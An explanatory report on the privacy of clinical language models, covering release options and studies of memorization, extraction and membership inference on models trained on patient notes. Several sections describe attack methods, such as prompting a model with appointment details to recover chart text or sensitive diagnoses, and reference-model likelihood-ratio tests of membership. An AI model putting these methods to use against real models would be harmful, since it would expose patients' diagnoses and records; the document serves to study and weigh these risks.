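# Privacy of clinical language models: deciding whether to release models trained on patient records

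## What is a clinical language model, and what does releasing one mean?

A clinical language model is a language model trained, or further trained, on patient records, mainly the notes that clinicians write. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a text or fill a gap in it. Its predictions depend on its weights (also called parameters), the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Hospitals, universities and companies build clinical language models to predict which patients will return to hospital, to summarise notes, and to help with billing codes and clinical decisions. Because real records shape the weights, a model can sometimes reproduce parts of those records or reveal, through its behaviour, whose records it was trained on. Anyone who wants to share such a model has to decide who may use it and how.

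### What a patient record contains

A hospital record contains both structured data and free text. One example is MIMIC-IV, a research database from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes tables of laboratory values, medication orders and bedside measurements from admissions between 2008 and 2019. Other tables hold diagnoses in the codes of the International Classification of Diseases, which trained staff assign for billing after reviewing the signed notes. The free text, stored separately, consists of discharge summaries and radiology reports. Before sharing the data, the team removed names and other identifiers and shifted all of a patient's dates by the same amount, which hides the real dates but preserves the intervals between events.

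According to *Large Language Models for Clinical Narrative Processing*, clinicians still depend on free text for histories, symptoms, care plans and details that standard codes cannot convey. For example, the note accompanying a code for depression may record that the depression began after a divorce and that the patient's employer does not know about it. Such details make notes valuable for training, but they are also what patients would least want strangers to read.

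Developers also have a practical reason to prefer notes. Most older prediction tools need structured inputs, which are laborious to prepare. *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives this as part of the reason most medical prediction algorithms never reach clinical use. It proposes using the notes directly as input, since doctors already bring a patient's scattered information together when they write them.

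### How developers train the models

The first stage, pretraining, needs no human labels because the correct answers are words already in the text. Jiang and colleagues pretrained a model called NYUTron on 7.25 million notes about 387,144 patients of NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system. They hid random words in the notes and adjusted the model's weights until it predicted them well. Other models learn to predict the next word instead.

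Fine-tuning is a later, shorter round of training on examples of one task, such as discharge notes labelled with whether the patient came back within 30 days. The NYUTron team then connected the fine-tuned model to the hospital's record system, where it processed each discharge note after the treating physician signed it.

Researchers usually score such predictions by AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random true case above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1.0. NYUTron reached about 0.80 on readmission, so in about four out of five random pairs it gave the patient who returned a higher score than the patient who did not. Pretraining helped mainly by reducing the number of labelled examples needed. NYUTron needed about 10,000 to reach 0.75, while the same kind of model without pretraining needed about 100,000.

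A cheaper option is continued pretraining, in which the developer continues pretraining an existing general model on clinical text, usually before any fine-tuning. *From Generative Modeling to Clinical Classification* (2026) traces this sequence through a line of biomedical models. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, did this to the general model Qwen3.5-9B, using 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients of small family practices. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, instead trained their Lang1 models from scratch on 80 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of NYU Langone records mixed with 627 billion tokens of internet text. Training the one-billion-parameter version took about 30 days on 64 processors and cost roughly $180,000. They report that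 continued pretraining would have cost less, but that its gains level off earlier.

Patient records can enter at any of these stages. A hospital that fine-tunes a general model on its own discharge summaries has made a clinical language model, even if the pretraining data contained no patient records.

Models also differ in their output. Wornow, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *The shaky foundations of large language models and foundation models*, reviewed 84 models and sorted them into two families. Fifty worked on clinical or biomedical text. The other 34 took in a patient's history, mostly as codes, and returned a representation, a long list of numbers that condenses the history. A second program can use this list for prediction. Some text models also return representations rather than prose.

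The difference matters for privacy because a model that generates text, unlike one that returns only numbers, can write out a sentence from someone's chart. But the difference is one of degree. NYUTron belongs to the BERT family, whose models fill gaps and produce representations rather than compose notes. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, attacked a model of this kind by giving it a patient's name followed by a blank and ranking the conditions that fitted best. Some models of coded records also do more than produce representations. Rajamohan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models for Clinical Records at Health System Scale*, trained one that generates the clinical events of a patient's next visit.

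### Forms of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, from fully closed to fully open, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a similar scale. Four forms of release cover most of the options for models trained on patient records.

| Form of release | What the recipient can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
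| Use inside one hospital | Staff run the model through the hospital's own systems | Choose the users, log queries, change or withdraw the model |
| Query service | Outsiders send inputs and receive outputs, through a web page or from their own software | Limit the number of queries, filter outputs, close accounts, withdraw the model |
| Gated weights | Approved applicants download the weights after accepting conditions | Refuse applicants and enforce the agreement, without seeing what recipients run |
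| Open weights | Anyone downloads, runs, alters and passes on the model | Improve later versions; copies already made stay out of reach |

One intermediate arrangement is a query service that lets customers fine-tune the model on their own data. Another is for the developer to place the model in a secure research environment and keep the weights there. Such an environment is a controlled computer system where approved researchers analyse patient data and staff check outputs before they leave.

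Researchers get access to gated weights in much the same way they already get access to sensitive data. To use MIMIC-IV, for example, a researcher must complete training in human research and sign a data use agreement. Lehman and colleagues noted in 2021 that developers typically posted model weights publicly without such requirements, even when the training data was subject to them.

The biggest difference on the scale is between a query service and a download. A controlled query service lets the developer enforce rules of use, monitor behaviour and revoke access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits this approach, called "structured access", to Toby Shevlane. Once recipients download the weights, they can copy, modify, host and share them without the developer being able to see or stop it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*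 (2026) therefore calls open-weight release irreversible. Gated weights have the same technical problem, because the agreement gives the developer someone to hold responsible but no way to delete copies.

An attacker who downloads the weights can also probe the model without the rate limits and logging of a query service. They can run millions of prompts, inspect the probability of every word, examine the model's internal numbers, and try again years later with a method that did not exist at release. Output filters help little here, since whoever runs the model can leave them out. *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2026) regards filters and safety fine-tuning as supplementary controls even on a query service, because they may block known patterns of disclosure while the memorized information stays in the weights.

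The order of these decisions matters because a developer who starts with a query service can publish the weights later, but one who has published the weights cannot go back to offering the model only through queries.

### How a model can disclose patient information

The information at risk is mostly protected health information (PHI), health information that the US law HIPAA protects because it can be tied to a person. For example, a clinic note that gives a woman's name, date of birth and HIV diagnosis is PHI.

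Memorization is a model's retention of specific training content, rather than of patterns shared by many records, such as the link between diabetes and the drug metformin. A model that can complete a sentence found only in one man's discharge summary has memorized that sentence. Repetition makes memorization more likely, and clinical notes contain a lot of repeated text because clinicians copy it from one visit's note to the next. Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues (2026) warn in *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* that unusual sequences are also especially vulnerable, and in medicine these often come from the records of patients with rare diseases.

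Extraction means getting a model to output content from its training records. For example, someone might type the heading of a patient's latest visit note and receive a continuation copied from her chart. Output that isn't an exact copy can also do harm. If the model lists a patient's HIV medicines, it reveals her diagnosis without quoting her chart, so Ronaghi and colleagues count disclosed diagnoses separately from copied text. Conversely, a stock phrase such as "negative for chest pain" can match a patient's note word for word and reveal almost nothing about her.

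Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given person's record was in its training data. It can reveal a diagnosis even if the attacker never reads the record. Tonekaboni and colleagues give the example of an image model trained on tissue slides from a breast cancer cohort. Anyone who establishes that a particular woman's slide was in the training data learns that she probably had breast cancer. This attack uses the model's numerical representations, so the model doesn't need to generate text.

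How much an attacker can achieve depends heavily on prior information, which is what the attacker knows about a patient before querying the model. Ronaghi and colleagues arrange this information in tiers. The lowest tier is what an acquaintance might know, such as age, occupation and number of children. The second is a partial medication list, which a pharmacist or caregiver could have. The third is the content of an appointment reminder, which includes the patient's name, date of birth, visit date, provider and practice location. The highest is a fragment of the clinical note. The privacy problem is different if an attacker needs half the chart to extract a diagnosis than if the appointment reminder is enough.

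AUROC can score attacks as well as forecasts. If an attack on HIV status has an AUROC of 0.82, it ranks a random patient with HIV above a random patient without it 82 times in 100. That figure alone does not prove a leak, because a model can guess from other information. For example, age and sex help predict who has had an abortion. Researchers therefore run the same attack on similar patients whose records were not in the training data. The difference between the two scores is training-attributable leakage, the part of a disclosure that occurs because the patient was in the training data.

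### What is at stake

The harm to patients depends on what information is disclosed and who receives it. Ronaghi and colleagues worked with a clinical collaborator to select six diagnoses whose disclosure can do substantial damage: depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, bipolar disorder, HIV and abortion. They cite dangers such as stigma, discrimination by employers and insurers, legal consequences and violence between people who know each other. Their tiers illustrate how the last could arise, since a violent partner may well see an appointment reminder on the kitchen table and so have the prior information that an attack on the model needs.

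Aroua and colleagues expect leaks to harm hospitals too, by violating HIPAA, creating legal liability and eroding patients' trust. Lost trust could harm patients medically if they begin to hide a drinking problem or a past abortion from their doctors. This is plausible, but it is not a measured effect of clinical language models.

Tonekaboni and colleagues take leakage from models seriously, but they concede that ordinary data breaches are often a simpler way to get the same information, and that the prevalence and severity of leakage remain poorly quantified. A hospital still cannot dismiss the risk, because it chooses whether to publish a model, and publishing one may expose records that no breach has exposed.

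Withholding a useful model also has drawbacks, mainly for people outside the institution that built it. NYU Langone can use Lang1 without releasing it, while a small hospital without millions of notes, or without $180,000 for computing, cannot build its own. The cost of training and the difficulty of getting data were already the main arguments for sharing weights when Lehman and colleagues wrote. The loss may be largest when the best models are withheld. In 2023, Wornow and colleagues found that developers had published almost all clinical text models except the ones that seemed to perform best, which were trained on private hospital records.

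How much others would gain is less certain. Jiang and colleagues tested Lang1 on five tasks, including predicting readmission, death in hospital and insurance denial. After fine-tuning, the one-billion-parameter version averaged an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.81 for a fine-tuned general model seventy times its size and 0.60 for GPT-4o without fine-tuning. It also outperformed a general model of similar size on readmission data from the Boston hospital behind MIMIC, which suggests that the benefit can extend to other hospitals. But the general models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and hospitals now have access to far stronger ones, so the gap may have narrowed.

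Other comparisons favour general models. *Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders* reports that general models, given coded records rewritten as plain text, matched a specialised records model across 15 clinical tasks without any private training data. *OpenTumorBoard* (2026) tested nine open-weight models on questions from tumour boards, the meetings at which specialists discuss a cancer patient's treatment. The best medical model, with 70 billion parameters, only equalled a general model with 14 billion. However, medical models need not be trained on patient notes, and the test involves discussion, whereas Lang1's tasks involve forecasting. The case for accepting a privacy risk is therefore strongest where a developer can show that, on the task in question, a model trained on patient records beats a current general model that was not.

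## What have tests recovered from models trained on patient records?

Extraction tests on clinical language models have given very different results. In 2021, Lehman and colleagues could not reliably recover patients' diagnoses from BERT models trained on hospital notes. Five years later, Ronaghi and colleagues gave a newer model the details of a patient's last appointment, and 96% of the notes it wrote contained passages copied from that patient's chart. The two studies differed in their models, their notes, and what they assumed an attacker would know, all of which affect how much patient information a test recovers.

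### Why models memorize clinical notes

During pretraining, each adjustment to the weights makes the next word in the training text a little more probable. General patterns predict much of a clinical note, but not the name of a patient's surgeon or the year she broke her hip, so a model can get those words right only by memorizing them. Each time the same sentence reappears, it pushes the weights further in the same direction.

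Hospital records are unusually repetitive. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, analysed all 104 million notes written about adult patients at Penn Medicine, a Philadelphia health system, from 2015 to 2020. They counted a word as duplicated if it fell within a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. By this measure, 50.1% of the text was duplicated. The share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020, although part of the rise may come from the study's design, because notes from 2015 had fewer earlier notes in the data to match. Clinicians copy text because the software requires a new document for every visit, and copying keeps old but still relevant information in view. Duplication approaches 60% in the largest records, so the sentences that recur most in training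 data tend to come from patients with many visits.

The risk to a patient depends on whether the repeated text is about her. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 23,630 hospital progress notes in which only 18% of the text was newly typed, while 46% was copied and 36% came from templates. Template text recurs across many patients' records, but text copied from visit to visit recurs within one patient's record and may state her diagnosis twenty times.

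Clinicians often change details such as a dose or a date in text they copy, but these small edits do little to prevent memorization. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) planted ten copies of a passage in a model's training data and tested whether the model's behaviour revealed that the passage had been there. The test had an AUROC of 0.90 when the copies were identical and 0.87 when each copy had four tokens replaced. A program that deletes only exact duplicates would therefore leave much of the risk in place.

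Developers may be able to clean records more thoroughly before training, removing much of the repetition without losing much clinical information. Cahoon and colleagues removed template text and repeated copies from the charts of 1,000 Stanford patients, which shortened the charts by 47.3%. In other groups of patients, models extracted facts and predicted outcomes about as well from the shortened notes as from the originals. The team aimed to reduce computing costs and did not measure memorization.

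How much a model memorizes from a passage also depends on how much other training data there is. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted biographies and other passages into general training text, some once and some up to 256 times. Their models memorized a passage better when it made up a larger share of the training data, and could forget a passage that appeared only early in training. They advise diluting sensitive text with other data and placing it early. Continued pretraining on notes alone does the opposite, because the patient records come last and undiluted. By this reasoning, the Lang1 models should retain less from each note, because their developers mixed NYU Langone records with about eight times as much internet text.

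Models memorize more when they are larger or train for longer. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compared two sizes of Meditron, a model trained on medical literature. Given the opening of a public clinical guideline, the 70-billion-parameter version reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens of the original in 22% of cases, and the 7-billion-parameter version did so in 10%. The study also tracked a model during ten passes through a set of patient records. Copying had risen substantially by the third or fourth pass, while the model's diagnoses of new patients kept improving until the seventh. Between the seventh and tenth passes, copying rose from 7.5% to 11.6% of records and accuracy fell. Stopping training when accuracy peaks therefore limits memorization but doesn't prevent it.

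Removing copies does not help patients whose records are unusual, such as people with rare diseases. The review *Building an Ethical and Trustworthy Biomedical AI Ecosystem* describes an "onion effect" in other models. When researchers removed the most exposed records from the training data, records that had seemed safe became vulnerable.

Repetition does not explain every result. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models on 26,306 German discharge summaries to write the follow-up plan. The input contained people's names, but the plans the models learned to write did not. The team then gave each model the 50 tokens that preceded a name and checked whether it produced that name. The fine-tuned models produced between 1 and 40 correct names each, compared with between 1 and 51 before fine-tuning,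 so most of the correct names were probably guesses from context.

In the smallest Llama model, a name's frequency in the summaries explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorized them only when the team raised the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) about tenfold. Szep and colleagues suspect that a name's context and its usefulness for the task matter more than its frequency. Repetition probably matters more in continued pretraining, where the model is trained to predict every word of the note, including the header.

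### Early tests on BERT

Lehman and colleagues asked whether a hospital could safely publish a BERT model trained on notes that still contained patients' names. They used MIMIC-III, an earlier release of the Boston hospital database. Its curators had removed the names, so the team inserted invented ones drawn from US population statistics. The tests covered the 27,906 patients whose names appeared in at least one note.

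In the main test, the attacker supplied a name and the model ranked possible conditions. On diagnoses taken from billing codes, the standard model's AUROC was 0.61. An attacker would have done better by ranking conditions only by how common they were, which scored 0.93.

Other approaches did no better. The team trained a second program to read diagnoses from the model's internal numbers, and it scored 0.92 with the patient's name and 0.93 without it. The team also tried to tell from these numbers which names had been in the notes. This scored 0.51, practically the same as for a BERT model never trained on the notes.

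To make the attack easier, the team also inserted the patient's name before every sentence of the notes, but this barely changed the main result. For the same reason, they trained a version only on sentences stating which patient had which condition. On conditions extracted from the notes' free text, this version scored 0.78, still below the 0.93 from frequencies alone. Because it had trained on exactly the facts the attack was meant to recover, its low score reflects the weakness of the attack at least as much as the safety of the model.

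In one attack, Lehman and colleagues had several models generate 500,000 short passages each and looked for sentences containing both a patient's name and a medical condition. For the standard clinical model, the patient actually had the condition in 23.5% of such sentences, compared with 12.2% for the BERT model without clinical training. They could not tell whether the clinical model had memorized individual patients or had learned which conditions were common in the hospital. They advised developers to consider releasing only models trained on fully de-identified data.

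These findings do not carry over to today's generative models. Lehman and colleagues warned that larger models and models that write text might leak more, and BERT models are poor at writing text. *Exploring prompts to elicit memorization in masked language model-based named entity recognition* explains that researchers can test a generative model by giving it the start of a training document and checking whether it continues the document word for word. This test doesn't work on a BERT model fine-tuned for a task such as labelling names, because fine-tuning replaces the part of the model that predicts words. Models of coded records also need different tests, because they produce codes rather than sentences.

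The attack was also harder because only 0.3% of the sentences in MIMIC-III mention a patient's last name, which leaves a model little data for connecting names with conditions. Other hospitals and clinics put the name at the top of every note.

A later result on the same database shows that the type of model and test can matter a lot. Li and colleagues tested Me-LLaMA, a generative model with 13 billion parameters whose training data included MIMIC-III notes. Given the first 50 tokens of a note, it reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens of the rest in 15.3% of cases. A smaller version of Llama 2, the general model that Me-LLaMA was built from, did so in 0.1% of cases. The notes contain no real names, so this result demonstrates copying but not the exposure of identifiable patients.

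### Fine-tuning on Yale inpatient records

Li and colleagues also ran a test on records that contained identifiers. They fine-tuned a model on the records of 10,000 patients, out of 13,000 whom Yale New Haven Health admitted through its emergency departments between 2014 and 2024. Each training example paired a patient's illness history and laboratory results with a list of diagnoses. After fine-tuning, the model's first diagnosis was correct for 54.8% of new patients, up from 48.6%.

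The test for memorization was to give the model the beginning of a training record and check whether its continuation contained at least 30 consecutive tokens (about 20 words) from the original. The table shows the share of records with such a match for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters.

| Tokens of the record given to the model | 50 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 4.2% | 7.2% |
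| After fine-tuning | 2.3% | 3.9% | 17.3% | 23.8% | 28.2% |

The first row is a baseline, measured before the model had trained on these records. Its matches at longer inputs probably come from stock phrases and text that recurs within a record. After subtracting them, training still raised the match rate by about 21 percentage points at 500 tokens. Exact copies of 50 tokens or more were much rarer, occurring for 5.5% of records even with the longest input.

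The team next searched 10,000 outputs of the fine-tuned model for PHI and checked each item against the patient's record. They confirmed 3,192 instances: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Their definition of PHI is broader than HIPAA's list of identifiers and includes the names of clinicians and hospitals, so not all 901 names belonged to patients. They report the count only for the fine-tuned model, so we can't tell how many of the ages and dates a model without fine-tuning could have guessed, or copied from the part of the record it received.

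Reviewers also closely read 200 outputs that overlapped with the original records and found 30 items that the automatic detector had missed, though 23 of these were patients' genders, which HIPAA does not list as an identifier. They found another 98 details that they considered sensitive but that fell outside the definition of PHI. Nineteen of these concerned abuse of alcohol or other substances. Others were milder, such as a statement that the patient's daughter had provided the medical history.

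In all these tests, the attacker already holds part of the patient's record. This makes the tests useful for finding out whether the model memorizes, but less useful for judging the risk from someone who has never seen the chart. However, Li and colleagues did not try to find the most that a determined attacker could extract, so the figures are not an upper limit.

They also tested whether later fine-tuning erases what a model memorized earlier. They compared the smaller Meditron model before and after fine-tuning on medical exam questions, looking for copied passages of at least 50 tokens. With inputs of 500 tokens, 87% of the clinical guideline passages reproduced by at least one version were reproduced by both. With inputs of 50 tokens the figure was 72%, and for journal abstracts it ranged from 50% to 76%. All of this text was public, so the percentages may not apply to patient notes,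 but the result gives hospitals reason to doubt that fine-tuning a model for a new task will remove what it memorized in pretraining.

Li and colleagues divide memorized content into beneficial, uninformative, and harmful kinds. They call accurate recall of medical knowledge beneficial, since a model should be able to repeat the criteria for a diagnosis. Uninformative memorization covers boilerplate and template language. Harmful memorization includes patients' details and other content specific to the training data, such as the answer options of exam questions. Copying rates count all three kinds together. The team read 800 passages that Meditron had copied from its public training data, and 192 contained the same disclaimer from a medical website.

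### What an attacker needs to know

Ronaghi and colleagues tested attacks by people who do not have the patient's chart. Their model was the version of Qwen3.5-9B further trained on family-practice notes, with identifiable records from 192 practices in 44 states. The average patient contributed 14 notes, typically spread over almost four years. The researchers had the model write a note about a patient using each tier of prior information, from personal background up to a fragment of the latest note.

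The first test measured copying, again by matches of 30 tokens. When the attacker knew only the patient's personal background, an average of 4.8% of the generated note came word for word from the patient's chart. When the attacker had appointment details, plus the patient's complaint and its history from the latest note, the figure was 85.6%. The largest increase came with the appointment details, before the attacker had any clinical text. With those details, outputs that contained copied text drew on an average of 2.8 different notes, so the date of a single visit exposed other parts of the patient's history.

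The team also checked whether each output attributed any of the six sensitive diagnoses to the patient. They edited the attacker's information to remove medicines that would have revealed the diagnosis, and excluded patients whose note fragments mentioned it. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged the outputs. A human check found that it inferred diagnoses too readily from symptoms alone, so a reviewer went through 1,084 such verdicts and reversed 890. The published results include these corrections.

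The team selected 400 patients for each diagnosis to measure how much leakage came from training. Half had notes in the training data and half did not. In each half, about 100 patients had the diagnosis and 100 did not. The team matched the groups on age, sex and number of notes.

| What the attacker knows | Average AUROC, six diagnoses | Abortion | HIV | Depression | Average gain over matched outsiders |
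|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, marital status, occupation, number of children | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| The same, plus name | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| The same, plus name and some medicines | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Name, date of birth, visit date, provider and practice location | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.22 |

When an attacker had only public information, results were close to chance and no better for patients in the training data than for other patients. Adding a name and a few medicines helped little. Appointment details helped much more, especially for abortion and HIV, where results for training patients exceeded those for other patients by 0.29 and 0.32. Adding parts of the clinical note produced more copied text but did not consistently improve the recovery of diagnoses.

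The jump has two possible causes, and the study did not test them separately. Appointment details single out a patient more precisely than age and occupation do. They also open the notes in this collection, so the model received the start of a real note and only had to continue it. At the lower tiers, it received background facts in a format unlike its training text. A more skilful attacker with the same facts might therefore still succeed where these tests gave near-chance results. The team also generated only one output per patient at each tier, whereas a real attacker could generate many.

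The team computed the AUROC figures only from outputs that affirmed or denied the diagnosis. With appointment details, that was 76 of 200 training patients for abortion and 62 of 200 for HIV, so most patients' outputs gave no answer. The figure of 0.91 for abortion comes from comparing about 64 patients who had the diagnosis with about 12 who did not, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.84 to 0.98. For HIV the interval is wider, from 0.70 to 0.93.

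When the model attributed HIV to a patient from appointment details, it was right every time, and for abortion it was right 98% of the time. These figures also cover only patients whose outputs gave an answer. Of the patients with an answer about HIV, 79% had it, so saying yes for all of them would have been right 79% of the time. In an ordinary practice, where few patients have HIV, even occasional false alarms would make a positive answer much less reliable. Only about half of the patients tested had each diagnosis, but for abortion and HIV the share was far higher among those whose outputs gave an answer. An attacker could therefore learn something just from whether the output addressed the diagnosis, which the accuracy figures don't measure.

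The matching was also imperfect. Among patients with HIV, the proportion of women differed noticeably between those in the training data and those outside it. This probably explains little of the gap, because within each group the patients with and without HIV were well matched. The team also did not match patients by practice or provider, which could be a more serious problem. Appointment details include both, so the model may have used what it had learned about a particular doctor's patients. Training on patient records would still have caused the disclosure, but not necessarily training on the attacked patient's own record.

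### Template text and patient-specific text

The high copying rates overstate how much the model reveals about individuals. Ronaghi and colleagues found that 36% of the memorized tokens were template text, such as section headings and standard lists of symptoms the patient does not have, when the model was prompted with appointment details. In the section that reviews symptoms organ by organ, the share was about 87.5%. They also searched the whole training collection for each copied passage and found that 45% of the passages appeared in more than one patient's notes and 4.9% in the notes of more than 8,000 patients.

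The remaining text is the main privacy concern. Passages from the history of the present illness and past medical history mostly contained clinical information found in only one patient's notes. Of the passages that were both clinically revealing and unique to a patient, 37.5% appeared in several of that patient's notes. Ronaghi and colleagues take this as a sign that copying text forward increases memorization. That is likely, but the other 62.5% appeared in a single note, so cleaning up repeated text would not have removed them from the training data.

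These rates may not apply to a hospital's own model, because several choices in the study made leakage more likely or more visible. The notes still contained names and other identifiers, which many developers would remove first. The team deliberately trained the model only on patients with at least one of the six diagnoses, to study the people whom disclosure would hurt most. Two-thirds had anxiety and almost half had depression. With conditions this common, the model mentioned depression in about three-quarters of its outputs, which may be one reason it distinguished so poorly between patients with and without it.

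The team also tested the model after continued pretraining, without the post-training that turns a model into a chat assistant. Post-training might make the model less likely to continue a note word for word, but it might also make it more likely to answer direct questions about a patient.

The length of training probably mattered too. The model went through the notes three times. Its prediction errors on the notes of patients held back from training were lowest after the first pass and rose after the second and third, while its errors on the training notes kept falling. This is a typical sign that a model is learning its training data rather than patterns that apply to new patients. A developer watching the errors on the held-back notes would have had reason to stop after one pass. Ronaghi and colleagues measured leakage only after the third pass, so we don't know how much of it stopping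 earlier would have prevented.

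## Can someone tell whether a given patient was in the training data?

Extraction works only if a model writes out part of a patient's record, whereas membership inference needs only a small difference between the model's responses to records it trained on and its responses to others. In tests on medical models, membership inference failed for most patients but succeeded almost every time for a few. The best evidence for this pattern comes from models that make predictions from images, heart tracings and coded records. Researchers have tested clinical language models less thoroughly.

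### How the attack works

According to *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), a statement from the Technical University of Munich, an attacker needs access to the model, a record to check, and computers running similar models. The record could be a chest X-ray or a passage from a clinic note, perhaps stolen in a cyberattack.

Training usually makes a model slightly more confident about the records it trained on. Confidence is the probability that a diagnostic model assigns to the correct diagnosis, or that a language model assigns to the actual words of a passage. For language models, researchers usually report this as the loss, which is low when the model predicts the words well.

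Confidence alone is a poor guide, because some records are easier to predict than others. Any medical model will predict a stock phrase well, and it may predict a strange sentence badly even after training on it. The attacker therefore estimates how confident a model would be about this record without having trained on it, using reference models, which are similar models that the attacker trains or downloads.

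The attack tests two hypotheses: the record was in the training data, or it was not. In the most thorough version, the attacker trains many reference models, half with the record and half without, and measures each model's confidence on the record. The results form two bell curves, one for each hypothesis. The attacker then measures the target model's confidence on the record and calculates how likely that value is under each curve. The likelihood ratio is the likelihood under "in the training data" divided by the likelihood under "not in the training data". If the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, the attacker concludes that the target model was trained on the record.

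For example, suppose models trained without a patient's X-ray typically give the correct diagnosis a probability of 50%, and models trained with it typically give 88%. Researchers convert these probabilities to log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), which follow a bell curve more closely. The two averages are then 0 and 2. If both curves have a variance of 1 and the target model gives 88%, that result is about 7.4 times as likely if the X-ray was in the training data as if it wasn't.

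This is evidence but not proof. If the attacker initially thought the patient had a 1 in 100 chance of being in the data, a ratio of 7.4 raises that chance only to about 7%. Researchers therefore often report how many training records an attack correctly identifies when it wrongly flags only 1% of other records.

### When membership reveals a diagnosis

Learning that a patient was in the training data matters only if it tells the attacker something new. In Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, Moritz Knolle of the Technical University of Munich contrasts an attack that reveals someone is a UK citizen, which does little harm, with one that reveals a particular cancer treatment. If a model was trained on everyone a large general hospital treated, membership in the training data shows only that the person was a patient there, but if it was trained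 only on patients of an HIV clinic, membership shows that the person probably has HIV. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016), an early paper on the attack, warned that membership could reveal a patient's disease in this way.

Knowing that someone was in the training data can reveal sensitive information about them, even when the model's purpose does not. Ronaghi and colleagues selected patients who had at least one of the six sensitive diagnoses, so anyone who knew this and established that a woman was in the training data would learn that she had at least one of them.

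A successful attack may not be a privacy breach, because the attacker must already have the patient's record, and a clinical note often states the diagnosis that membership would reveal. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) argues that detecting membership does not by itself indicate a privacy risk, especially if the training data were de-identified, and that the attack is far more worrying when it works with little prior information.

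The objection is weaker when the record reveals little by itself. TUM gives the example of a model that predicts from routine blood tests whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. The presence of someone's blood test in that model's training data makes it likely that they have or had cancer, which the test alone does not show. In TUM's hypothetical case, an insurer learns this years after a patient's recovery and charges her more.

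### Tests on clinical language models

In *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models*, Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu (2021) ran early tests on BERT, a smaller version called DistilBERT, and GPT-2, which generates text. They trained each model on the notes of 70% of the patients in a collection and kept the other 30% for comparison. Their main data were MIMIC-III and notes from UMass Memorial Health Care in Massachusetts.

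In the simplest attack, the attacker guessed that a passage was in the training data if the model's loss on it was below the average loss on that data. Other attacks required access to the model's weights. The most successful of these measured how strongly each passage would change the weights if the model trained on it again. To learn how to interpret this measurement, the attacker needed some passages whose membership in the training data was already known.

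Leakage here means the share of training passages the attack correctly flagged minus the share of other passages it wrongly flagged. GPT-2 leaked most, at about 7%, and DistilBERT leaked least. At 7%, an attack might flag 57% of training passages and 50% of the others, which would tell an attacker very little about any one passage.

Two of their other findings matter more for patients. Leakage rose when the attacker averaged the loss over all of a patient's passages, because this combines many weak signals. In most of the models that trained for more than one pass, leakage was also higher for patients with rarer combinations of diagnoses. Learning that a UMass patient was in the training data could also reveal that they had cardiovascular disease or cancer, since the team had selected the UMass patients for having these conditions.

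The low figures were partly due to the weak attack. *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks* (Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) tested two attacks on BERT models that Lehman and colleagues had trained on MIMIC-III. The first used only the target model's loss and had an AUROC of 0.66 on single passages. The second compared the target model with a reference model, a BERT trained on medical research papers, and had an AUROC of 0.90. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of passages outside the training data, the second attack identified 79% of training passages and the first identified 16%. When the second attack combined all of a patient's notes, its AUROC was 0.992.

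This is consistent with the weak results that Lehman and colleagues got with the same family of models, because the two attacks started with different information. Lehman and colleagues tried to tell from a patient's name alone whether it had appeared in the notes, while Mireshghallah and colleagues assumed an attacker who had the notes. The later result shows that a developer can't treat an attack that failed without a reference model as evidence of safety. The reference model didn't need to be trained on hospital notes, so an attacker could use one without access to any hospital's data.

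In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) tested Llemr, a more recent model that answers questions about patients' records. Its developers had fine-tuned it on questions and answers based on MIMIC-IV. The team compared the model's loss on the answers in 10,000 question-answer pairs from the training data with its loss on the answers in 10,000 pairs from the data held back for evaluation.

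The attack was barely better than guessing. Its AUROC was 0.539, and when it wrongly flagged 1% of held-back pairs, it correctly flagged 1.46% of training pairs. Attacks that focused on the words the model predicted least accurately did about as well, with AUROCs of up to 0.55.

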